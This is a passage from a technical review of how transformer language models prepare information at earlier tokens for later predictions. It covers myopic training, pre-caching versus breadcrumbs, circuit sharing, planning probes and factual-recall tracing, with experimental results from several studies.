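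A small gap might suggest that models spend little of their capacity on later tokens. That doesn't follow. Take a text of two tokens, with separate weights for each position. Let $\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*$ be the best weights overall and $\tilde\theta_1,\tilde\theta_2$ the myopic ones. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\big[\ell_2(\tilde\theta_1,\tilde\theta_2)-\ell_2(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*)\big]}_{\text{malus}}-\underbrace{\big[\ell_1(\theta_1^*)-\ell_1(\tilde\theta_1)\big]}_{\text{bonus}}$$

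The bonus is what position 1 gains on its own prediction by ignoring position 2. The malus is what position 2 loses as a result. For longer texts, Wu and colleagues get the same split by switching the positions to myopic weights one at a time and adding up the changes. (They write the bonus as a negative number and add it.)

Both parts can be large and still nearly cancel. Suppose the first column has room for one feature and must choose between X and Y. The numbers below are invented, and give the reduction in loss that each feature brings:

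| Case | Feature | At position 1 | At position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | X | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| | Y | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Near-twins | X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Y | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.05 |

Myopic training picks X in both cases because X is better at position 1. Ordinary training picks Y because its total is higher, and the gap between the totals is 0.05 in both cases. With rivals, the ordinary model uses its whole first column to prepare for later tokens. The myopic model is therefore better by 0.50 at position 1 (the bonus) and worse by 0.55 afterward (the malus). With near-twins, the ordinary model gives up almost nothing at position 1, so the bonus is 0.01 and the malus is 0.06.

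Computing the bonus exactly would take a separate training run for every position. Wu and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, the local myopia bonus. It starts from an ordinary trained model with weights $\theta^*$ and asks how much better each prediction could be if the present column stopped working for anyone else while still receiving the past that the ordinary model prepared:

$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\Big)$$

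To estimate the local bonus, they freeze the ordinary model and train a second one from scratch, whose attention reads earlier positions from the frozen model. In the table above, the local bonus would be 0.50 for the rivals and 0.01 for the near-twins. Training gives a lower bound on the bonus, because the definition uses the best possible $\theta$ and training only finds a good one.

### Sums of sines

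Wu and colleagues first built a task on which preparation should pay. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ from the standard normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The target is

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The model has to repeat its input when the switch is off, and add up $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs when it is on. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is useless at position $n$ because the sum there includes only earlier inputs.

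The model is a two-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. One good method computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in layer 1 of every column, whatever the switch, and then has layer 2 fetch and add the ten earlier results. Without preparation, layer 2 must fetch the ten raw inputs and compute all the sines in a single feedforward block, which is a hard function for a small block to fit. Attention makes this harder because a head adds up the inputs it fetches before the feedforward block receives them, and the sum of the inputs doesn't determine the sum of their sines.

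They trained on 30 million sequences of 64 positions for each value of $p$. The losses below are divided by $p$, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. The last column is the chance that the switch is off at all of the next ten positions, which leaves the stored sine unused.

| $p$ | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Stored sine never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 90% |
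| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 0% |

Ordinary training nearly solved the task every time, and myopic training did little better than answering zero. The row for $p=0.01$ is the most striking because the ordinary model did well even though it would never use nine in ten of the sines it stored.

To check that the ordinary models were working ahead, Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from the residual stream. A linear probe can't compute the sine on its own, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship. Before layer 1, the stream at position $n$ held $x_n$ and no sines. After layer 1, it held $\sin(10x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2, it also held the ten earlier sines, all along one shared direction, as they would be if the network stored their sum.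 This order matches the first method. In the myopic models, individual neurons looked more like a crude version of the second method.

So training produces pre-caching when the data require it, even when it rarely helps. But breadcrumbs can't arise in this task because, apart from the raw input, nothing that helps at position $n$ also helps later. Ordinary text lies somewhere between pure pre-caching and pure breadcrumbs, and the sine task doesn't show where.

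### GPT-2 on short texts

For text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. They trained ordinary and myopic models, the local myopic model described above, and a model that couldn't read earlier positions, so it predicted each token from only the one before. The third column gives $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain.

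| Model | Loss | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 | 26 |
| No access to the past | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is $3.40-3.28=0.12$, and the local bonus is $3.28-3.26=0.02$. Access to the past lowers the ordinary model's loss by $5.33-3.28=2.05$, so the gap is $0.12/2.05$, or about 6% of that benefit. The myopic model gets the other 94% even though its training doesn't reward it for preparing information for later tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis for small language models.

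They also compared the two models position by position on a 100,000-token sample of longer texts, where the average difference was 0.10. The myopic model was better at the start of the window, since it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it soon fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. Its early lead is direct evidence that ordinary training gives up some accuracy at early positions to improve predictions at later ones.

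This pattern is also a reason to distrust an average over 64 tokens. Models today run on contexts of many thousands of tokens, where the few early positions at which myopia helps would barely affect the average. The average gap would probably be larger, but we can't say by how much, because the gap might level off.

### Is 0.12 a lot?

Wu and colleagues rely on the local bonus as well as the gap. They interpret a bonus near zero to mean that the trained model does not significantly trade off predicting the next token against preparing for later ones. Some readers have objected that the gap is the more relevant number, and that 0.12 is a substantial effect.

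There is a good case for the objection. Over a 64-token text, a loss difference of 0.12 per token means that the ordinary model gives the actual text about 2,000 times the probability that the myopic one does, on (geometric) average. For comparison, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, trained standard transformers of several sizes, and increasing the size from 379 to 831 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.11. They used different text and much longer contexts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that losing the off-diagonal terms raises the loss about as much as halving a model's size.

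The 6% figure also depends on dividing by the full 2.05 that the past contributes. Most of that 2.05 may come from seeing which tokens came before, which takes hardly any computation at earlier positions. A fairer baseline would let each column read the earlier tokens but none of the results that the layers computed from them. Pre-caching could account for a much larger share of the improvement over that baseline, but Wu and colleagues didn't train such a model.

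The gap is the better measure of whether training makes columns prepare for later ones, while the local bonus is the better measure of whether that preparation crowds out present prediction, which in GPT-2 it mostly doesn't. By definition, pre-caching doesn't have to hurt the present prediction. If a column has spare room, it can store a feature for later without making its own prediction worse. The local bonus would then be zero however much the feature helps, but the gap would include the benefit. Together, the two numbers put the malus at roughly $0.12+0.02=0.14$, so preparation helps later predictions about seven times as much as it hurts present ones. This ratio is only approximate, since the local bonus is a stand-in for the bonus in the formula.

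### Larger models

A 124-million-parameter model is small, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap depends on size using the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one further on 10 million 64-token sequences, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap in loss grew with size. They call pre-caching "non-negligible" at 2.8 billion parameters and suggest that larger models plan ahead in a way that small ones can't.

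The trend is the paper's most important result for understanding current models, but also one of its least secure. Ten million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from the released Pythia checkpoints, which had already learned any pre-caching during ordinary training. The measured gap is too small if some of that pre-caching survived myopic training, and too large if myopic training damaged circuits that relied on pre-cached features without leaving enough time to learn new ones that use breadcrumbs.

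Training settings also varied with model size, with the smallest model using five times the learning rate and eight times the batch size of the largest. Ordinary and myopic runs of the same size shared their settings, so this variation doesn't cast doubt on the sign of each gap. But some of the gap's growth with size could reflect how far training moved each model from its starting checkpoint.

### Multiplication and padding

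Arithmetic is a more natural test of working ahead than sines, and the effect there was large. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 10 million multiplication problems with up to eight digits per number. Each digit is a token, the least significant digit comes first, and zeros pad every number to the same length. With padding to four digits, $21\times34=714$ becomes

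$$1\;2\;0\;0\;*\;4\;3\;0\;0\;=\;4\;1\;7\;0\;0\;0\;0\;0$$

An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of problems right and the myopic model got 26%. Both models were nearly perfect when either number had three digits or fewer, and both failed completely when both numbers had eight.

The padding allows a neater test. At the zeros after "4 3", the model has already read every digit of the problem and only has to predict another zero or the equals sign, so features about the product don't help with that prediction. Ordinary training still pushes those columns to work on the multiplication, through the off-diagonal terms from the answer, which myopic training leaves out.

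Wu and colleagues therefore trained models on numbers of at most five digits, padded either to five or to ten. The longer padding puts at least five more zeros after the second number, which in a 12-layer network means 60 extra cells of the grid. The ordinary model improved with longer padding. The myopic model got much worse:

| Digits | Ordinary, padded to 10 | Myopic, padded to 5 | Myopic, padded to 10 |
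|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 4 × 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 5 × 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

They take this as a sign that ordinary training teaches the model to use the zero positions. They suggest that the myopic model does worse because a longer input makes it harder for attention to find the right tokens. If so, the ordinary model faced the same difficulty, but the extra columns helped it more than they hurt it. The evidence is indirect, since they measured accuracy and didn't probe the zero columns for partial products. But the experiment isolates the training signal, because the two models had the same architecture and data and differed only in the off-diagonal terms.

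### Evidence from 2026

Rofin and colleagues repeated myopic training on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, again with 64-token passages. Going by the Pythia trend, their tiny models should have shown a very small gap. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap of 0.76, which is six times the GPT-2 gap. They conclude that coherent text needs pre-caching.

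Part of the difference may come from the method. As they describe it, they cut the gradient after computing the keys and values of earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues cut it just before. With their cut, $W_K$ and $W_V$ learn only from a column attending to itself, so they aren't trained to make information at earlier positions usable by later ones. The resulting model is bad both at preparing information for later tokens and at reading it from earlier ones, and the gap reflects both weaknesses. The data differ as well, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

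They also give a general reason to expect a gap. Some useful mechanisms need two layers of attention. An induction head, for instance, continues a repeated phrase by finding where the current token appeared before and copying what came next. It relies on an earlier layer having marked each position with the token before it. If that mark never helped any position's own prediction, a model trained myopically could never learn it. In natural text the previous token usually does help predict the next one, so a myopic model could still learn the mark as a breadcrumb.

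Monea and colleagues tested the competition between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones at larger scale, with models of up to 1.68 billion parameters, contexts of 4,096 tokens and 20 billion tokens of training text. They split the gradient into the same two parts as Wu and colleagues but kept the future terms. After each input token they inserted a blank token and made the prediction there. Later positions can read the input token's keys and values throughout the text, but the blank token's only for the next 64 tokens. The computation at input tokens can then specialise in preparing for later tokens, while the computation at blank tokens mostly predicts the next one.

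The extra tokens also double the amount of computation, which could improve predictions on its own. As a control, Monea and colleagues trained a version with the same blank tokens in which the blank column does both jobs. Validation losses were:

| Parameters | Standard | Extra token, both jobs together | Extra token, jobs separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131M | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
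| 379M | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831M | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68B | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The advantage over the standard model widens with size, from 0.042 to 0.068, and Monea and colleagues expect it to keep growing. The widening comes from the extra computation, though. Separating the jobs adds about 0.02 at every size, so there is no sign in these runs that the conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones gets worse as models grow. The 0.02 is close to the local bonus that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the match may be a coincidence, since Wu and colleagues removed the need to prepare for later tokens while Monea and colleagues moved that work to a different column.

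The result is also modest because each size had one training run, apart from a check with three random seeds at 131 million parameters. The two kinds of column still share all their weights, so any competition over the weights, as opposed to the room in a column's residual stream, would remain.

Monea and colleagues also checked whether the separated models relied on what they had stored by limiting each model's long-term memory to the most recent 64 tokens. Across model sizes, the damage was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large for the separated models as for the control. Columns that don't have to predict evidently store more information that later columns need.

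Other researchers have looked for preparation in models that are already trained, which lets them study larger ones. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) examined Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. For example, in models that plan, a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". Planning ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

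This kind of planning isn't quite pre-caching, because a representation of "accountant" at the position before "an" improves the very next prediction, so even myopic training would reward it. Rhyming couplets are a better test, because a line's last word has little bearing on how the line begins. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested couplets in more than ten sizes of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. At the line break, a linear probe could decode information about the coming rhyme, and it decoded more from larger models in all three families. But activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input and checks whether the output changes, showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on the rhyme information.

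## Shared weights as a third source of reusable features

Ma and Rui's probes found information about a coming rhyme at the line break even in models that didn't use it there. It isn't obvious why a network would compute things that don't help with the next token, since training only lowers next-token errors. To explain this, Rofin and colleagues define a feature as the projection of the residual stream onto a fixed direction $w$, and call it useless at a position if some optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. They then trace which part of the training signal produced such features.

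### Splitting the gradient at one cell

Take the cell of the grid at position $i$ and layer $k$, with residual stream $h_i^{(k)}$. Rofin and colleagues sort the gradient by whether it passes through this cell on its way back to the weights. To do this they use a stop-gradient, which treats $h_i^{(k)}$ as a constant in the backward pass, as myopic training does with earlier columns. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\bar\ell_j$ for the same loss with the cell blocked. The two have the same value and differ only in their gradients. The total gradient is then

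$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\big(\ell_i-\bar\ell_i\big)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\nabla_\theta\big(\ell_j-\bar\ell_j\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\,\bar\ell_j}_{\text{shared}}$$

Subtracting the blocked gradient from the full one leaves the part that passes through the cell. The direct part comes from next-token prediction in the cell's own column. The pre-cached part comes from columns further right, whose errors reach the cell through attention. The shared part is the gradient that doesn't pass through the cell. The three parts sum exactly to the full gradient because the blocked terms cancel. Columns to the left of $i$ can't depend on the cell, so they contribute only to the shared part.

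Wu and colleagues sorted gradients by pairs of positions, whereas the labels "direct" and "pre-cached" depend on the chosen cell. If the error at position 40 flows back through attention to position 12, its gradient is direct for the cells it passes at position 40 and pre-cached for those it passes at position 12.

A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so it can compute a feature even where that feature doesn't help predict the next token, an effect called circuit sharing. For example, a network might track whether the text is inside a quotation. This helps wherever the quotation might close, but not in the middle of a long word, where the next fragment is nearly certain. The network computes it there anyway, because the weights it learned from other positions also run at this one.

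Circuit sharing fits neither of Wu and colleagues' categories, breadcrumbs and pre-caching. A breadcrumb helps the current prediction, but the quotation feature doesn't help in mid-word. Pre-caching requires error from a later prediction to have flowed back through this column during training, but the feature would appear in mid-word even if no later column ever read it there. Its keys and values are still stored in the KV cache, where later columns can use them.

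Myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing, because the model still uses the same weights at every position. The myopic GPT-2 kept 94% of the benefit of context, which Wu and colleagues credited to breadcrumbs. Some of that 94% may instead come from circuit sharing, and their experiment can't separate the two.

### Untied training and the influence measure

Rofin and colleagues remove circuit sharing with untied training, which uses one set of weights for the columns before a chosen position $m$ and another for the columns after it. The second network still reads the first network's KV cache, and gradients still flow back through attention, so the first can learn to compute features that help the second. But features useful only to the later columns no longer appear in the earlier ones just because the weights are shared. Combining untied with myopic training also blocks those gradients,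 so the first network learns nothing from any token after $m$. Columns on the same side of $m$ still share weights, so untying removes sharing only across the boundary.

Removing a source shows whether a feature can do without it, but not how much the source contributed in an ordinary run. For that they need a measure of credit. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of training. The feature mismatch of some earlier weights $\theta$ is

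$$R(\theta)=\tfrac12\Big(\langle w,h_i^{(k)}(\theta)\rangle-\langle w,h_i^{(k)}(\theta^*)\rangle\Big)^2$$

which is zero once the feature has its final value. The influence of a gradient part $G$ is the rate at which $R$ changes when the weights move along $G$:

$$I(G)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}R(\theta+\varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\langle\nabla_\theta R,\,G\rangle$$

Gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the mismatch falls by about $\eta\,I(G)$. Summing these reductions over all training steps divides the credit for the feature among the direct, pre-cached and shared parts.

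In an invented example, the feature now has the value 0.2 and will end at 1.0, a mismatch of 0.32. The next step raises it by 0.02 through the direct part and 0.08 through the shared part. The credits are $0.8\times0.02=0.016$ and $0.8\times0.08=0.064$, which add up to 0.080. The mismatch falls by 0.075, slightly less than the total credit, because the formula treats the curve as a straight line over each step.

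The measure depends on $w$ and $\theta^*$, which exist only after training. So Rofin and colleagues train the model once, fit linear probes to get the directions, and then train it again from the same starting weights with the data in the same order, computing influences as they go. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient using running averages, so a step is no longer a plain sum of the parts. To make the step additive again, they keep a separate average for each part and rescale them all by the same factor. The method is practical only for small models.

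### Two counting tasks

Both toy tasks start with ten random tokens from an alphabet of three. In Majority, the model must then produce the token that appeared most often. In Conditioned Majority, it must produce the token that most often came straight after an "A". Because the tokens are random, no feature the model builds while reading them helps it predict the next random token.

Majority needs a single attention head that averages over the input. Conditioned Majority needs two layers working together: the first marks each position with the token before it, and the second collects the positions marked "A". Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with ten random seeds for each setting. Average accuracy on the first answer token was:

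| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The two-layer circuit, which resembles an induction head, never forms without pre-caching because the mark it depends on never helps a position's own prediction when the tokens are random. The myopic models still did better than guessing, presumably by using some cruder rule. Removing circuit sharing did not reduce accuracy, as expected, because errors on the answer can still reach the input columns through attention.

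The probe results were less tidy. Models with both sources removed had the weakest representation of the useless features, and restoring either source improved it substantially. In Majority, influence at the input positions was mostly shared, then switched to direct at the tenth token, where the model first has to answer. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching clearly produced the mark in the untied models, but the ordinary models showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that gradients from the answer positions helped the ordinary models find a less robust shortcut. If so, sharing weights can also make a good circuit harder to learn.

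### The Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and capture the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Researchers like the game because a transformer trained only to predict legal moves from earlier ones learns to encode the state of the board, which it is never shown. Later work found this "world model" fragile. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned sequence models on many tiny synthetic datasets and checked how they generalised. The Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board.

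Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on about five million random games. They counted a square as useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
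|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct influence is clearly positive for useful squares and indistinguishable from zero for useless ones. This difference explains the bias that Vafa and colleagues found. Useless squares still get some signal, which is why probes can recover them. Circuit sharing supplies more than three times as much of that signal as pre-caching (6.4 against 1.8, using the midpoints of the intervals).

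So a model can hold a lot of information that only later moves need, even if little of it comes from the gradient that rewards preparation. This result rests on a single training run, though, and covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Rofin and colleagues call the square-by-square results quite noisy. Pre-caching also mattered more than you would expect from its small share, since the myopic Othello model trained erratically, never caught up with the ordinary one, and encoded the board much less well.

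### Syntax without pre-caching

For natural language, they used the four-layer TinyStories models whose myopia gap was 0.76, with ten seeds for each kind of training. They probed for 21 features: ten parts of speech, ten grammatical relations, and how far through the original story the token was.

Probes recovered the grammatical features about equally well from myopically trained and ordinary models, and in the ordinary models direct influence was larger than pre-cached influence at every layer. This makes sense because knowing that a token is an adjective helps to predict the noun after it. The grammatical features that later columns read are thus mostly breadcrumbs, computed for the current prediction and then reused.

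Story position behaved differently. In the two middle layers, its pre-cached influence was larger than its direct influence. This began at a fairly distinct moment during training, which may mark the formation of a circuit that uses story position. But one feature can't account for a difference in loss of 0.76, and these probes didn't cover whatever else the ordinary models compute for later tokens.

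### Why the TinyStories gap is so large

Neither Rofin and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested why this gap is so much larger than GPT-2's, so the explanation below is inference.

The TinyStories models, whose residual stream holds 128 numbers, are far smaller than GPT-2, so the Pythia trend suggests they should suffer less from myopia, not more. The Pythia results don't support the argument that a tiny model suffers more because its last column has so little room to redo work that earlier columns skipped, although the smallest Pythia model still has 14 million parameters.

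Where the gradient is cut probably matters more. Rofin and colleagues cut it after the keys and values, so their myopic models get little practice at making earlier columns searchable. This isn't always harmful, since the myopic models solved Majority perfectly. But Majority requires only an even average over the input, while predicting a story requires heads that pick out the right name from several sentences back. In GPT-2, access to earlier tokens reduced loss by 2.05, so losing a bit over a third of a benefit that size would produce a gap of 0.76 on its own.

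Training length could contribute too. The TinyStories models trained for 1,000 steps and GPT-2 for about 9,000. The myopia gap compares the best models of each kind, but a gap measured after a short run also includes any difference in how fast they learn. Rofin and colleagues favour another explanation, that coherent stories need preparation. They may well be right, since a children's story returns to the same few characters and objects throughout. Training one small model on both datasets with both cuts would separate these explanations and take little compute.

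### Later and immediate effects in Gemma 2

Nobody can retrain a large model twice to compute influences. For a finished model, Rofin and colleagues instead remove a feature at one position and watch the predictions change. Let $d_j$ be the change in the predicted probabilities for the token at position $j$, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their ratio compares the later effects with the immediate one:

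$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and each of the nine after it by 0.01, then $Q = (9 \times 0.01)/0.02 = 4.5$. They prove that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, assuming that the model fits its data perfectly and that the change is small. The approximation holds only near the finished weights, so $Q$ can't show how the feature arose earlier in training. $Q$ also doesn't measure circuit sharing.

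They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model with two billion parameters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can label many of these directions. The autoencoder had 16,384 features at layer 15. For each one, they took texts where it was strongly active and measured its effects over ten further tokens. They dropped features with almost no effect, which left 14,565.

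Features at both extremes tended to be about code and formal structure. The highest ratio, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for class and method definitions, and the top ten also included function calls, licence terms and colons. The lowest included references to scripts in web pages (0.002) and the article "An" (0.011). A language model classified the features as formal or not, using automatically generated descriptions. Log-normal fits gave $Q$ a spread of 1.63 for formal features and 1.23 for the rest. Artificially strengthening high-$Q$ features made the model being studied write more code and punctuation, but strengthening low-$Q$ features did not.

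Rofin and colleagues conclude that formal tasks such as parsing code need pre-caching, which is plausible because an opening bracket constrains tokens far to its right. But the value of 13,700 may reflect predictable syntax as much as preparation, because the ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Code has many positions where the next token is almost certain, and removing a feature there barely changes the next prediction, whatever the feature does later. The numerator also adds up as many as nine positions, so a feature that affected every token in the window equally would score about 9 without favouring the later ones.

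### Why look-ahead doesn't show planning

Some researchers have taken look-ahead, the fact that later tokens can be predicted from a hidden state at the current position, as a sign that models prepare for the future. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured look-ahead in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". The paper tested whether "York" can already be predicted from the residual stream at "in".

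Their best method copied that one vector into an unrelated run of the model, after a short prefix optimised to bring out its content, and let the model continue. It recovered the token after the next one over 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy on this token peaked around the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the immediate next token peaked at the last. Accuracy on the later token also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where GPT-J was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably inflates these figures.

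A model can represent information about a later token without preparing for it. To predict "New", the model needs to represent New York, and that same representation also makes "York" predictable. Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching and breadcrumbs as rival explanations of look-ahead, and Rofin and colleagues tested them on Gemma 2. They trained linear maps from the residual stream to the tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on. If pre-cached features explained look-ahead, the features with high $Q$ should have aligned best.

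The correlation was negative at every distance, so features that mostly affect later predictions contributed less to look-ahead than features that mostly affect the next one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from the similarity between what neighbouring predictions need rather than from implicit planning.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the test doesn't fully support the second. A feature for "inside a class definition" can alter dozens of later predictions without identifying any particular token, so it would be of little help to a linear map trained to predict the token four places ahead. Look-ahead probes can therefore miss pre-caching, and they can also detect breadcrumbs that look like pre-caching. Their range is also short. Ma and Rui found that, on ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing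 from overall token frequencies.

Work on the same model suggests that it does sometimes plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a feature as planning only if it points to a particular future token and if suppressing it early changes the next token and the tokens in between and makes the future token disappear. Asked to rhyme with "grab it", Gemma 2 2B ended its line with "habit", but no feature met these conditions, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. On programming problems, they found a mixture of planning and improvisation.

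In one of these problems, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, it wrote a comma to introduce a sorting rule that ends in the index 1. A feature for "1" was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

Like the plan for "accountant", this one already pays off at the very next token, so its feature needn't score high on $Q$.

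## What trained models compute at earlier tokens and read back later

A model can hold information at a position and never use it, as Ma and Rui found for rhymes at the line break. To show that a later column depends on an earlier one, researchers change the computation and check whether the answer changes, using interventions such as overwriting the residual stream in one cell, stopping one column from attending to another, or setting a layer's output to zero.

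Nearly all of this work studies trained models without retraining them myopically or with untied weights. Deciding whether a stored result is a breadcrumb or pre-caching therefore takes some judgement about how much the result could have helped predict the next token at the position where the model computed it.

### Facts gathered at the end of a name

GPT-2 XL, an old model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find which cells of the grid carry the fact. They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors for the name's tokens. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring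 the original residual stream in one cell, and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered.

Restoring the last column near the top of the stack worked, as expected, because the answer comes out there. Restoring cells in the middle layers at the last token of the name also worked. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feedforward block's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the feedforward blocks in the name's column at their noisy outputs, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher ones still did. So the fact seems to enter the stream in the middle layers, as the feedforward blocks process the name.

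Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of one middle feedforward block, and 99.8% of the edits succeeded on a standard test. This is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems, because other researchers have since changed facts by editing layers that this kind of tracing doesn't pick out, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

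Geva and colleagues applied the output step of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to the residual stream in the name's column and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, far more than in other columns. Setting ten consecutive early feedforward blocks to zero in that column of GPT-2 XL cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

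To find out when the last column reads this material, they blocked its attention to chosen tokens within a window of nine layers (five in GPT-J) and moved the window up the stack. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the last column read the relation, "owned by", in earlier layers than it read the name. Blocking the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%.

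The last column then appears to use the relation as a query. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's answer, such as "Apple", was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's update to the last column. In the name's own column, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was picking one fact out of many rather than copying an answer that already stood out.

This is a clear case of reuse. "Beats Music" comes before "is owned by", so the causal mask prevents its column from depending on which fact will be needed. The network gathers a broad set of facts about the company once, and any later column can read the relevant one.

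Other models don't all do this in the same way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feedforward blocks matter most for recalling facts in GPT-style models, while attention matters more in Qwen-based models. Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of left to right, are closer to GPT-2. In the noise-and-restore tests of *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), all four such models had an early site at the last token of the name, mostly in the feedforward blocks, and a late one at the answer, mostly in attention.

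The diffusion result is evidence about why the facts are present at the name. Training usually scores these models only on the blanked-out tokens, so the column at a visible name has no scored prediction of its own. Any facts computed there must either help other columns or be a side effect of shared weights. An ordinary language model does make a prediction at the name, so this doesn't settle the question for GPT-2, but the pattern can evidently arise without breadcrumbs.

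In ordinary models, facts looked up at the end of a name can fit either description. After "Beats Music", the next word might be "announced" or "streams". Features for "company" and "music" help predict that word, so they are breadcrumbs. A feature for the owner, "Apple", hardly helps. If the network looks it up there anyway, training probably reinforced the lookup because it helped predict later tokens, or because the owner's name did come next in other texts.

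### Two-step questions that run out of layers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions. They removed the ones a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance by giving "Yoko Ono" even when the prompt left out the performer.

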